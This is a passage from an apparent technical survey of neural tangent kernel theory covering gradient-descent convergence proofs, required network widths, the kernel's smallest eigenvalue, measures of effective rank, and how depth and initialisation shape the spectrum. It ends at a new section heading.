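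As m grows, this share approaches (π − θ)/(2π), where θ is the angle between the two inputs. The smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel, λ₀, is 0.5 for two inputs at right angles but only 0.0029 for two inputs one degree apart. Du and colleagues proved that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

At the initial weights, K is an average over m random units, so it is close to its limit when m is large. A width of order (n²/λ₀²) log(n/δ) makes λ_min at least ¾λ₀ with probability 1 − δ.

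Training can change K only by switching units on or off. If a vector w moves by a distance of at most R, its unit can switch at the input x only if w·x started within R of zero. This has probability below R, so small movements switch few units. Adding up the possible changes over all n² entries of K shows that λ_min stays above λ₀/2 as long as no vector moves further than a distance R of order δλ₀/n², which does not depend on the width.

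The distance that the vectors actually travel does depend on the width. The factor 1/√m in the network limits the speed of each vector to √(n/m)|r|. While λ_min is at least λ₀/2, |r| shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/2), so the total distance is at most

2√n |r(0)| / (λ₀√m)

even if training continues forever. Once m is large enough for this distance to be less than R, the argument closes. To break the eigenvalue bound, some vector would first have to travel the distance R while the bound still held, and the formula rules that out. Solving for m gives a sufficient width of order

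n⁶ / (λ₀⁴δ³)

The same width is enough for gradient descent with a learning rate η of order λ₀/n². Each step then multiplies the squared residual by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2.

This result goes further than the theorem by Jacot and colleagues, which proves that the kernel stays constant over a fixed training time in the limit of infinite width. But the sufficient width is enormous. For 1,000 examples, the factor n⁶ is 10¹⁸, and reducing the angle between two inputs from 90 degrees to one degree multiplies the factor 1/λ₀⁴ by more than 900 million.

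Du and colleagues also trained networks of several widths on 1,000 random inputs with random labels. In wider networks, the loss fell faster, fewer units switched, and the largest movement of any weight vector was smaller. The experiment supports the mechanism of the proof but does not test whether the width has to grow as n⁶.

### The proof for deep networks

In a deep network, K is a sum of matrices, one for each layer's weights, and none of them has a negative eigenvalue. If the matrix for one layer has full rank, so does K. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applies this to the last hidden layer of networks with smooth nonlinearities. The main difficulty is that a small deviation in an early layer can grow as it passes through the later ones. For fully connected networks, the paper's sufficient width is of order n⁴/λ⁴ times a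 factor exponential in the depth, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting matrix for the last hidden layer. In residual networks, where each layer adds a small correction to its input, the deviations stay bounded and the exponential factor disappears.

The concurrent paper *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) studies deep ReLU networks. It assumes that any two inputs are at least a distance s apart and shows that the hidden layers preserve this separation up to a constant factor. The gradients of different examples therefore cannot cancel, and the squared gradient norm is at least a positive multiple of the loss throughout a region around the initial weights. For squared loss, the squared gradient norm is rᵀKr, so this inequality can replace a lower bound on λ_min in the convergence proof.

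A large gradient guarantees progress only if the loss does not bend too sharply along the way, so a further step deals with the kink in ReLU. The result also covers stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step. The sufficient width is polynomial in n, the depth and 1/s, with very high powers. Du and colleagues put it at n³⁰ times the thirtieth power of the depth.

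Allen-Zhu and colleagues objected that the rival proof showed only that the smallest eigenvalue, λ, is positive. If λ were exponentially small, the required width, of order n⁴/λ⁴, could be exponentially large. The objection is sound, and it led researchers to study the size of λ as a separate question.

### How the required size came down

The experiments by Lee and colleagues had suggested that the kernel drifts in inverse proportion to the width. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, proved this rate for deep networks with smooth nonlinearities, up to logarithmic factors. Because the kernel moves less than earlier proofs allowed, a width of order (n/λ)³ is enough for gradient descent to fit the data, where λ is now a lower bound on λ_min for the whole kernel. They assumed that any small group of inputs is linearly independent.

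According to the survey in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Oymak and Soltanolkotabi reduced the requirement in 2020, so that the square root of the number of weights need only exceed n. Also in 2020, Ji and Telgarsky showed that a width polynomial in log n is enough for two-layer ReLU classifiers trained with logistic loss, a form of cross-entropy. Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, had already proved a guarantee for certain deep networks in which the number of weights grows only linearly with n.

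The rank of K cannot exceed the number of weights P, so K can have full rank only if P grows at least linearly with the number of training examples. The next three results approach this limit by bounding λ_min directly.

Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, studied a linearised two-layer network with d inputs, m hidden units and md trainable weights. They drew n examples uniformly from a sphere and let n grow as a power of d. The kernel has full rank with high probability once md exceeds n by a factor polynomial in log(md). For ReLU, when n is larger than d but well below d², the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, approaches ¼.

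The value ¼ has a simple explanation. Random inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so about a quarter of the units are active on any two of them, while half are active on a single input. The infinite-width kernel is therefore approximately

K ≈ ¼G + ¼I

where G contains the inner products of the inputs, scaled so that its diagonal entries are 1. G has rank at most d, and a linear network would have nothing else. The nonlinearity contributes the second term, which adds ¼ to every eigenvalue. Montanari and Zhong then show that the finite kernel differs from the infinite one by a relative error of order √(n/md), up to logarithmic factors, so full rank survives once md is much larger than n.

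In their simulations with d = 20, K changed abruptly from singular to full rank as md passed n, and the training error fell to zero at the same point. The logarithmic factor may therefore be an artifact of the proof.

**Deep ReLU networks with one wide layer.** Before 2021, the known convergence rates for deep kernels gave a full-rank result only if every layer had a width of order n⁴. The result in *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar, 2021) requires only that one hidden layer, at any depth, have about n units, up to logarithmic factors. The other layers can be far narrower.

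They assumed independent random inputs with length of order √d, drawn from a distribution with "Lipschitz concentration". This means that any function that changes no faster than its input is rarely far from its average. Normal distributions, uniform distributions on spheres and the outputs of some image generators have this property. The number of examples may grow as any fixed power of d. Their lower bound on λ_min is proportional to the width of the wide layer under the common initialisation, which gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit.

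The proof uses the fact that the derivative of the output with respect to the weight from unit a to unit b in the next layer is the activity of a times the derivative of the output with respect to the input of b. Each layer's contribution to K is therefore an entry-by-entry product of two matrices, the first built from activities and the second from backward derivatives. By an inequality of Schur's, the smallest eigenvalue of this product is at least the smallest eigenvalue of the first matrix times the smallest diagonal entry of the second. It is enough for the activities of one layer to give n linearly independent rows, but this requires at least n units in that layer.

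*Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2023) shows that the kernel can have full rank on n examples even if the last two hidden layers each have far fewer than n units. If these layers have p and q units, each example's gradient for the weights between them contains all pq products of an activity and a backward derivative. About n of these weights are needed for the gradients of n examples to be linearly independent, so each layer can have about √n units, up to logarithmic factors.

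They make the same data assumptions as Nguyen and colleagues, but they require a smooth nonlinearity, which excludes ReLU, and widths that grow by at most a constant factor from one layer to the next. Under these conditions, they prove that λ_min is at least of order pq. For fixed weights, independent examples give independent rows. They subtract the averages from the activities, the backward derivatives and the complete rows, show that this changes little, and then apply a theorem about random matrices with independent rows.

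Bombari and colleagues point out that about a million weights are enough to fit random labels on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and 24 million are enough for 1.2 million ImageNet images. Both figures come to 20 weights per image, which is far closer to their result than to n⁶. But their theorem only describes how the required size grows with n. It doesn't give a usable size, because it requires pq to be much larger than n(log n)⁸, and (log n)⁸ is already about 190 million for 50,000 examples.

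| Source | Network | Sufficient size | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU | Width n⁶/λ₀⁴ | Zero training loss |
| Du and colleagues | Deep, smooth | Width n⁴/λ⁴ times a factor exponential in depth | Zero training loss |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep ReLU | Width polynomial in n, depth and 1/s | Zero training loss |
| Huang and Yau | Deep, smooth | Width (n/λ)³ | Zero training loss |
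| Montanari and Zhong | Linearised two-layer | About n weights | Full rank at initialisation |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Deep ReLU | One layer of about n units | Full rank at initialisation |
| Bombari and colleagues | Deep, smooth | About n weights between two layers | Full rank at initialisation |

The smallest sizes in the table guarantee full rank at initialisation, but they don't guarantee that training reaches zero loss. A narrow network has to move its weights further to fit the data, so its kernel can change more. Bombari and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges in their setting, but their proof uses a specially chosen initialisation. Montanari and Zhong's linearised model always converges because its Jacobian is constant, but an ordinary two-layer network follows that model closely only if its initial weights have a suitable scale.

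The last three results also treat the inputs as random draws, and real datasets often contain near-duplicates. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) instead gives a lower bound on λ_min for any fixed dataset whose points are sufficiently separated. It appends a constant 1 to every input as a bias term, so parallel inputs such as 1 and 2 become (1, 1) and (2, 1), which are not parallel. *Depth-induced NTK* (2025) gives a bound for a variant of the kernel defined through depth. This bound depends on the input dimension and has no hidden dependence on the number of layers.

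### What full rank implies for memorisation

A network memorises a dataset if some setting of its weights reproduces all the targets. Full rank at a single point w₀ is enough to construct such a setting in a network of twice the width. Since the rows of J are independent, some change Δ in the weights satisfies JΔ = y. Place two copies of the network side by side, one with weights w₀ + εΔ and the other with w₀ − εΔ, and let the output layer compute

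(f(w₀ + εΔ) − f(w₀ − εΔ)) / 2ε

As ε shrinks, this approaches JΔ, which is y. Montanari and Zhong use this construction to show that a two-layer network with 2m units can fit n arbitrary real-valued targets to any accuracy when md exceeds n by their logarithmic factor. The construction needs output weights of order 1/ε, so it proves that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them.

### Full rank is sufficient but not necessary

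Gradient descent can fit some targets even when the kernel lacks full rank. The network vwx, whose rank-1 kernel prevented it from fitting the targets (1, 1) on the inputs 1 and 2, can fit (1, 2), because the residual for those targets is always a multiple of the eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue. Training from v = w = 0.5 reduces the loss to zero, although λ_min is zero throughout.

The same holds for any network in the linearised regime. If the initial residual lies in the range of K, so that it has no component along eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, the loss goes to zero at a rate set by the smallest positive eigenvalue. A low rank therefore means that the network cannot fit some targets to first order, but it may still be able to fit the targets of the actual task.

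Memorising class labels requires even less. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) reviews constructions that memorise n suitably separated points with on the order of n^(2/3) weights. For large n this is well below n, so the kernel of such a network cannot have full rank at any setting of the weights. The weights in these constructions are chosen by hand, and gradient descent would not necessarily find them.

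To fit arbitrary real-valued targets exactly, a smooth network must have a full-rank kernel at some setting of the weights, but not necessarily the one where training starts. If the kernel were rank-deficient at every setting, then by Sard's theorem the reachable outputs would have zero volume in n-dimensional space, and the network could fit almost no choice of targets exactly.

### When the kernel degenerates during training

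Full rank at the start of training does not guarantee a fit, because the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, can later fall towards zero. For example, suppose gradient descent trains the model vwx on the single input x = 1 with target −1, starting from v = w = 1. The model can fit this target, for instance with v = 1 and w = −1. The kernel is the single number v² + w², which starts at 2, so it has full rank. Since v and w start equal and the residual vw + 1 is positive, each small gradient step reduces both weights by the same amount. They approach zero, so the output also approaches zero and the loss, half the squared error, approaches ½. The kernel has full rank at every step, but its only eigenvalue tends to zero and training stalls.

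A slightly different start, such as v = 1 and w = 0.9, avoids the problem. With very small steps, v² − w² stays at its initial value of 0.19 during training, so v² + w² can never fall below 0.19 and the loss goes to zero. The convergence proof therefore needs a fixed positive lower bound on λ_min throughout training. Large width is one way to get this bound, but suitable starting weights can also provide it, even in this two-weight network.

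Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, secure the bound without keeping the weights near their starting point. They add random noise to the gradient throughout training, together with a penalty on large weights. Suppose A is the event that the kernel is badly conditioned. They bound its probability at time t by its probability at initialisation, with an inequality of the form

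P_t(A) ≤ C · P₀(A)^(c/β)

where C and c are constants and a larger β means less noise. In a wide network P₀(A) is so small that the right-hand side stays small even after the exponent has weakened it.

For networks with smooth, bounded nonlinearities and outputs of order one at initialisation, the required width is of order (n/λ₁)² up to logarithmic factors, where λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that depends on the inputs. The theorem guarantees that the loss converges exponentially, but to a positive value rather than zero because of the noise. For networks with one hidden layer, Tsipory and colleagues prove that the loss goes to zero if the noise is eventually switched off. In their experiments the Jacobian moved away from its initial value, so the proof appears to cover more than lazy training.

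*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) allows the weights to move further but does not guarantee a perfect fit. The learning rate does not have to shrink as the width grows, and only one block near the output has to be very wide. Gradient descent then approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Every exact stationary point outside an exceptional set of weights is a global minimum, but the theorem does not rule out training ending near that set.

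### Fitting the training data and predicting new data

The convergence proofs give the same guarantee for correct and random labels, so they cannot by themselves explain why a network performs well on new examples. Kawaguchi and Huang found that networks covered by their guarantee generalised well on a natural dataset but not on a random one.

Montanari and Zhong calculated the test error for their linearised model. When n is much larger than d but much smaller than d², the model fits every training target exactly, including any noise, but on new inputs it performs about as well as a regularised linear regression. It therefore learns only the linear part of the true function, even though its kernel has full rank. In their simulations, the test error was highest near md = n, where the kernel first reached full rank and the training error reached zero. Adding more weights left the rank at its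 maximum of n, while the test error fell rapidly.

Good predictions do not require full rank either. In *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that deep ReLU networks of polynomial width can match the best possible rates for kernel methods without assuming that λ_min is positive. They replace that assumption with conditions on how smooth the target function is relative to the infinite-width kernel and how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues decay.

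## How many eigenvalues are large enough to matter

Exact rank counts every nonzero eigenvalue of K equally, but components of the residual with small eigenvalues shrink much more slowly. With η = 0.1, a component with eigenvalue 1 halves within seven steps, while one with eigenvalue 10⁻⁹ takes about seven billion. A network whose kernel has full rank may therefore be unable to fit its training set in a realistic amount of time.

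Several measures of effective rank are meant to count only the eigenvalues that matter, but they can give very different numbers for the same kernel. The example below uses a kernel with eigenvalues 9, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, with 1,000 training steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

### A threshold based on the training budget

Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, count the components that training can learn in a given number of steps. They developed the measure for networks that learn one task after another. Suppose that training lasts t steps and that a component counts as learned when at most a fraction γ of it remains. Each step multiplies the component by 1 − ηλ, so if K stays constant, the condition is

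(1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≤ γ

Taking the t-th root of both sides and solving for λ gives λ ≥ ε, where

ε = (1 − γ^(1/t)) / η

The epsilon-rank is the number of eigenvalues of K that are at least ε. For γ = 0.001, t = 1,000 and η = 0.1, γ^(1/t) is about 0.9931, so the threshold ε = (1 − γ^(1/t))/η is about 0.069.

| Eigenvalue | Factor per step | Fraction left after 1,000 steps | Steps needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
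| 9 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 3 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 66 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.00004 | 688 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.37 | 6,905 |

The exact rank is 4 and the epsilon-rank is 3.

For large t, the threshold is approximately ln(1/γ)/(ηt), so doubling the number of steps halves it. The epsilon-rank therefore depends on the training plan as well as the network and the data. A higher learning rate also lowers the threshold, but η must stay below 2/λ_max for training to be stable. With 1,000 steps and γ = 0.001, an eigenvalue smaller than about λ_max/290 falls below the threshold at every stable learning rate. In the example, λ_max/290 is about 0.031, so the eigenvalue 0.01 would not count at any stable learning rate.

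The derivation assumes that ηλ is at most 1. If ηλ is 1.999, the component changes sign at each step and shrinks as slowly as one with ηλ = 0.001, yet the epsilon-rank counts its eigenvalue.

The choice of γ involves a trade-off. Prakash and colleagues call eigenvalues below the threshold slow and prove that at least a fraction γ of the residual's slow part remains after training. If training succeeds only when the loss is at most v, the final residual can have length at most √(2v). Success therefore requires

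γ |r_slow| ≤ √(2v)

where r_slow is the slow part of the initial residual. They conclude that the initial residual must lie overwhelmingly along the fast eigenvectors unless it is already small. With γ = 0.001 the inequality is much weaker than that. It rules out success only if the slow part starts more than 1,000 times as long as the residual allowed at the end. A larger γ strengthens the inequality but lowers the threshold. At γ = 0.5 the threshold in the example is 0.007, so all four eigenvalues count, although more than a third of the slowest component remains after training.

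For cross-entropy loss, Prakash and colleagues apply the threshold to Q^½KQ^½, where Q is the matrix of softmax derivatives. This product has the same nonzero eigenvalues as JᵀQJ. Its epsilon-rank depends on K and, through Q, on the classifier's confidence.

### Other measures of effective rank

The remaining measures use only the eigenvalues and ignore the learning rate and the number of steps. Their values for the example are:

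| Measure | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 4 | Directions in which the outputs can move at all |
| Epsilon-rank | 3 | Components that training can fit within its budget |
| 99% energy rank | 2 | Eigenvectors needed for a close approximation to K |
| Entropy effective rank | 1.47 | How evenly the eigenvalues share their total |
| Trace divided by largest eigenvalue | 1.12 | How many eigenvalues can be close to the largest |
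| Condition number | 900 | How long the slowest component takes at a stable learning rate |

**Energy rank.** *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) defines the 99% energy rank of a matrix as the smallest k for which the k largest squared singular values make up at least 99% of the sum of all the squares. The paper applies this definition to K, whose singular values are its eigenvalues. In the example, the squares are 81, 1, 0.01 and 0.0001. The largest makes up 98.8% of the total and the largest two 99.99%, so the energy rank is 2. Keeping only those two eigenvalues and their eigenvectors reproduces K almost exactly but discards the component with eigenvalue 0.1, which is learned within 688 training steps. Applied to J, the same definition gives 3, because the squared singular values of J are the eigenvalues of K rather than the squares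 of those eigenvalues.

**Entropy effective rank.** Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The entropy effective rank is

exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

The exponential of the entropy of the shares p_i equals n if all n eigenvalues are the same and 1 if only one is nonzero. In the example the shares are 0.890, 0.099, 0.0099 and 0.00099, the entropy is 0.385, and its exponential is 1.47. If the residual has equally large components along all the eigenvectors and the training steps are small, p_i is the fraction of the initial decrease in the loss that comes from component i. Wang and colleagues use this exponential for the activities of the last hidden layer, and they use the energy rank for the NTK.

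**Trace ratio.** The trace of K is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion* (Murray, Jin and colleagues, 2023) defines effective rank as the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is 10.11/9 in the example. If this ratio is R, at most R/c eigenvalues are at least c times the largest, since otherwise their sum would exceed the trace. In the example, at most two eigenvalues could reach half the largest, and only the largest itself does. The ratio takes little computation because the trace is the sum of the squared lengths of the examples' gradients, and only the largest eigenvalue is needed.

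The **condition number** κ is λ_max/λ_min. It indicates how long training takes rather than how many eigenvalues are large. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2019) uses it as a measure of trainability. Since the learning rate η can be at most of order 1/λ_max, the slowest component decays at a rate of about 1/κ per step. With η = 1/λ_max, shrinking that component to 0.1% of its initial size takes about 6.9κ steps, or 6,200 in the example.

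One pair of nearly identical inputs can make κ enormous while hardly changing the other measures, because κ is the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, divided by the smallest. Xiao and colleagues found that a very deep network's kernel typically has one eigenvalue much larger than the rest. They therefore often approximate κ by dividing λ_max by a typical eigenvalue from the rest.

Of these measures, only the epsilon-rank changes when K is multiplied by a constant, and it too stays the same if the learning rate is divided by that constant. A trace ratio of 1.12 therefore gives no information about how many components training can fit, which in the example is three.

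### How the data shape the spectrum

Murray and colleagues proved that the trace ratio of a wide network's kernel stays small however many examples the dataset contains. They assume inputs of length 1, infinite width and initial variances that keep the signal at the same scale in every layer. Each entry of K is then a power series in the inner product of two inputs:

K_ij = c₀ + c₁(x_i·x_j) + c₂(x_i·x_j)² + …

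The coefficients are never negative. They depend on the nonlinearity, the depth and the initial variances, but not on the data.

Since x_i·x_i = 1, every diagonal entry is the sum of all the coefficients, and the trace is n times that sum. The constant term contributes a matrix with c₀ in every position, whose largest eigenvalue is nc₀. The other terms have no negative eigenvalues, so they cannot lower the largest eigenvalue of the total. Dividing the trace by nc₀ gives

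Tr(K)/λ_max ≤ (c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …)/c₀

and n cancels. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, c₀ is 44% of the sum, so the ratio is at most 2.3 for a hundred examples or a million. The corresponding limits are 2.4 for tanh and 1.1 for the sigmoid function.

The bound requires c₀ to be positive, which holds if the network has biases or if the nonlinearity has a nonzero average over normally distributed inputs. The bound does not apply to the kernel that Du and colleagues studied, where only the first layer is trained, because every entry has x_i·x_j as a factor, which makes the constant term zero.

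The constant term corresponds to moving all the outputs up or down together. This agrees with the measurement on MNIST by Jacot and colleagues, in which the leading eigenvector was nearly a constant shift. To see the influence of the data, Murray and colleagues subtract c₀ from every entry. They then apply the same argument to the linear term and prove that the trace ratio of this centred kernel is at most

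(c₁ + c₂ + …)/c₁ × Tr(XXᵀ)/λ_max(XXᵀ)

where the rows of X are the inputs. If the data vary mainly in a few directions, the centred kernel has a low effective rank too. They put the first factor at roughly 1.3 for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, but the coefficients they list give 1.68.

For example, when 101 points are spaced evenly around a circle, XXᵀ has two equal nonzero eigenvalues, so its trace ratio is 2 and the centred kernel's is at most 3.4. But no two of the points are parallel, so the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network has exact rank 101. With 1,001 points, the exact rank is 1,001 and the upper bound on the centred kernel's trace ratio is still 3.4.

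A similar bound holds at initialisation for finite-width ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If the initial weights are small enough and the width is a data-dependent multiple of the number of examples, the trace ratio of K is at most a constant times that of XXᵀ.

Murray and colleagues computed the kernels of networks of depth 2 and 5 and width 500 on 200 inputs, which were either photographs from the Caltech101 dataset or random vectors with no preferred direction. Every kernel had one dominant eigenvalue, which stood out more in the deeper networks. The remaining eigenvalues fell steeply for the photographs and much more gradually for the random vectors. A low effective rank can therefore come from the images rather than the network, so comparing the effective ranks of two networks requires the same inputs for both.

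The nonlinearity affects how quickly the small eigenvalues decay. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a three-dimensional ball. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and biases, the results of Murray and colleagues imply that the eigenvalue for patterns of frequency k is proportional to 1/k³. There are about k² independent patterns with frequencies up to k, so the number of eigenvalues above ε grows as ε^(−2/3). Since ε is inversely proportional to the number of training steps, training eight times as long makes the epsilon-rank about four times as large, until it approaches n. For tanh, the eigenvalues decay faster than any power of 1/k, and the epsilon-rank grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the training time.

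### How depth changes the spectrum

Xiao and colleagues calculated how the infinite-width kernel changes as a network gets deeper. The outcome depends on the variances of the initial weights and biases, through the number

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(z)²]

Here σ_w² is the variance of the weights before scaling by the width, φ′ is the derivative of the nonlinearity, and z is a normal variable with the same variance q as the input to a typical unit. When two inputs are almost the same, each layer multiplies the squared distance between them by about χ. Initialisation is ordered if χ is below 1 and chaotic if it is above 1. The boundary, χ = 1, is called the edge of chaos.

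Each layer's weights add a term to the kernel. After l layers, every diagonal entry is

q(1 + χ + χ² + … + χˡ⁻¹)

and the spectrum depends on how the off-diagonal entries compare with this sum.

With ordered initialisation, all inputs become alike as they pass through the layers, and every entry of K approaches q/(1 − χ), so K approaches a matrix of rank 1. At any finite depth l, K still has full rank n under the conditions of Jacot and colleagues' theorem, but every eigenvalue except the largest shrinks in proportion to lχˡ. With χ = 0.8, these eigenvalues fall by a factor of about 1,500 between 10 and 50 layers. For a fixed training budget, the epsilon-rank therefore drops to 1 as depth increases.

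Under chaotic initialisation, the diagonal entries of K grow as χˡ and the off-diagonal entries stay bounded, so K approaches a growing multiple of the identity matrix. Its condition number approaches 1, the entropy effective rank and the trace ratio approach n, and the 99% energy rank approaches 0.99n, rounded up. The learning rate has to shrink exponentially with depth, but with a suitable rate the network can fit any targets quickly.

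A network deep in the chaotic region can fit its training data but learns nothing useful about other inputs. The kernel's off-diagonal entries are small relative to its diagonal, so a training step on one example hardly changes the predictions for any other, and predictions on new inputs approach zero. Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 400 combinations of depth and weight variance. Deep in the chaotic region, every network reached perfect training accuracy but only about 10% test accuracy, chance level for ten classes. In the ordered region, training accuracy fell with depth while generalisation improved.

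**Initialisation at the boundary.** Here the diagonal entries grow as lq and, for smooth nonlinearities such as tanh, the off-diagonal entries grow as lq/3. The kernel approaches lq/3 times a matrix with 3 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. That matrix has one eigenvalue of n + 2 and n − 1 eigenvalues of 2, so

κ → (n + 2)/2

For ReLU the limit is (n + 3)/3. In both cases κ grows with the number of examples but stops depending on depth.

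For 1,000 examples and a smooth nonlinearity, the limiting kernel has exact rank 1,000 and a condition number of 501. With learning rate η = 1/λ_max, gradient descent removes the leading component of the error in one step and shrinks every other component to 0.1% of its initial size in about 3,500 steps. The epsilon-rank for that budget is therefore 1,000, but the entropy effective rank is about 188, the trace ratio is about 3 and the 99% energy rank is 1. Gradient descent can fit all 1,000 targets with this kernel, although it looks almost useless for training when judged by its energy rank.

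### Why a well-conditioned kernel can still be trivial

Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, in *The Curse of Depth in Kernel Regime*, calculated how fast the kernel approaches its infinite-depth limit. Away from the boundary, the entries for pairs of distinct inputs approach a common value exponentially fast. At the boundary, the kernel divided by the depth l approaches its limit at a rate of (log l)/l, so the kernel of a fairly deep network still depends on the inputs.

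They also proved that, for inputs on a sphere, every eigenvalue of the limiting kernel is zero except the one for constant functions. This is compatible with the finite condition number that Xiao and colleagues found at the boundary, which describes the kernel matrix on a finite training set. The limiting kernel has one value for every pair of distinct inputs and a higher value when an input is paired with itself. On a finite training set, the higher values lie on the diagonal and keep the matrix invertible. When the kernel acts on functions over the whole sphere, a different value at a single point has no effect, so only constant functions have a nonzero eigenvalue. The network can fit its training set, but doing so gives it no information about new inputs.

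St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, describe the same problem for infinitely wide ReLU networks. They prove that predictions can remain well behaved if the depth grows slowly enough with the size of the dataset and training stops at a suitable time. Earlier analyses usually let the depth or the training time go to infinity first.

Hayou and colleagues tested how depth affects accuracy on CIFAR-10. They compared linearised training, which keeps the initial kernel, with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The test accuracies for networks initialised at the boundary were:

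| Network | Linearised, 3 layers | Linearised, 30 layers | Linearised, 300 layers | Ordinary, 3 layers | Ordinary, 30 layers | Ordinary, 300 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ReLU | 48% | 48% | Failed | 55% | 56% | 30% |
| Fully connected, tanh | 48% | 48% | Failed | 56% | 57% | 58% |
| Convolutional, ReLU | 49% | 48% | Failed | 60% | 75% | 76% |
| Residual | 48% | Failed | Failed | 54% | 57% | 59% |

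With ordered initialisation, the linearised networks already failed at 30 layers, as the exponential rate would suggest. Ordinary training still worked for most 300-layer networks at the boundary. Because ordinary training can change the kernel, a very deep network can be more trainable than its initial kernel suggests.

### Residual connections and other remedies

Hayou and colleagues proved that a fully connected ReLU network with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, has the slow (log l)/l rate for every positive weight variance. It therefore behaves like a network at the boundary without tuning. With ordinary training, the residual networks in their experiment reached 59% at 300 layers with either ordered or boundary initialisation. The linearised residual network failed at 30 layers, where the other linearised networks at the boundary still worked, so the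 slow rate did not guarantee success.

Xiao and colleagues report that residual connections do not improve the condition number of a ReLU network that is already at the boundary. The connections also make the kernel's entries grow exponentially with depth, which forces the learning rate down. Layer normalisation can help with this, and another option is to scale down the residual branches. *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (2023) reviews earlier work on this scaling and reports that, when it is done properly, the outputs of an infinitely deep network at initialisation follow a Gaussian process with a universal kernel, one flexible enough to approximate any continuous function.

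Xiao and colleagues found that a single dropout layer, which randomly switches off units before the output, can keep κ finite under ordered initialisation. It acts roughly like adding a constant to the diagonal of K. In a convolutional network, average pooling over d image positions before the output makes κ about d times as large under ordered or boundary initialisation. For 20 images with 36 positions each, the limit of κ at the boundary rises from 11 to 361. Yet networks with pooling often generalise better, so a higher condition number does not imply a worse network.

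Graph neural networks make predictions about the nodes of a graph. Each layer averages a node's features with those of its neighbours, so the nodes become increasingly alike. Huang, Du and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards Deepening Graph Neural Networks* that this averaging causes the kernel to become singular exponentially fast with depth, even with boundary initialisation.

Residual connections in the averaging step slow this collapse, but it remains exponential. The second-largest eigenvalue of the averaging matrix, λ₂, controls the rate. If each layer keeps a fraction δ of the previous kernel, this eigenvalue becomes (1 − δ)λ₂ + δ. With λ₂ = δ = 0.5, it rises to 0.75, so after 20 layers differences shrink to about 0.003 of their original size instead of about a millionth.

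### When depth does not degrade the kernel

Depth can also improve conditioning, as Agarwal et al. (2020) proved for certain kernel matrices, including the NTK, in *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks*. The size of the improvement depends on how nonlinear the activation function is. Xiao and colleagues also found that conditioning improves with depth under chaotic initialisation, where κ approaches 1.

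A special initialisation can avoid the collapse altogether, even in a narrow network. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis of Deep Narrow Neural Networks*, studied ReLU networks whose width is only the number of inputs plus the number of outputs plus one. The initial weights copy the input from layer to layer, and one additional unit in each layer computes a random function of it. As the depth goes to infinity, the suitably scaled kernel for a single output approaches

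x·x′ + 1 + E[ReLU(g(x)) ReLU(g(x′))]

where g is a random function with a normal distribution. This limit still depends on the inputs. If it is positive definite, training in the infinite-depth limit fits the data. The collapse in other deep networks is therefore a consequence of how they are initialised, and depth alone does not cause it.

Most of these calculations let the width go to infinity before the depth. In *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022) studied fully connected ReLU networks whose depth is comparable to their width. They proved that the kernel's random variation grows exponentially with depth under chaotic initialisation and at the boundary between order and chaos, so a single network's kernel can be far from the average. The variation does not grow exponentially under ordered initialisation. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*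 (2020) reports experiments in which chaotic networks had well-conditioned kernels at every depth, but trained as the infinite-width theory predicts only when the depth was very small compared with the width.

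## Scoring architectures before training

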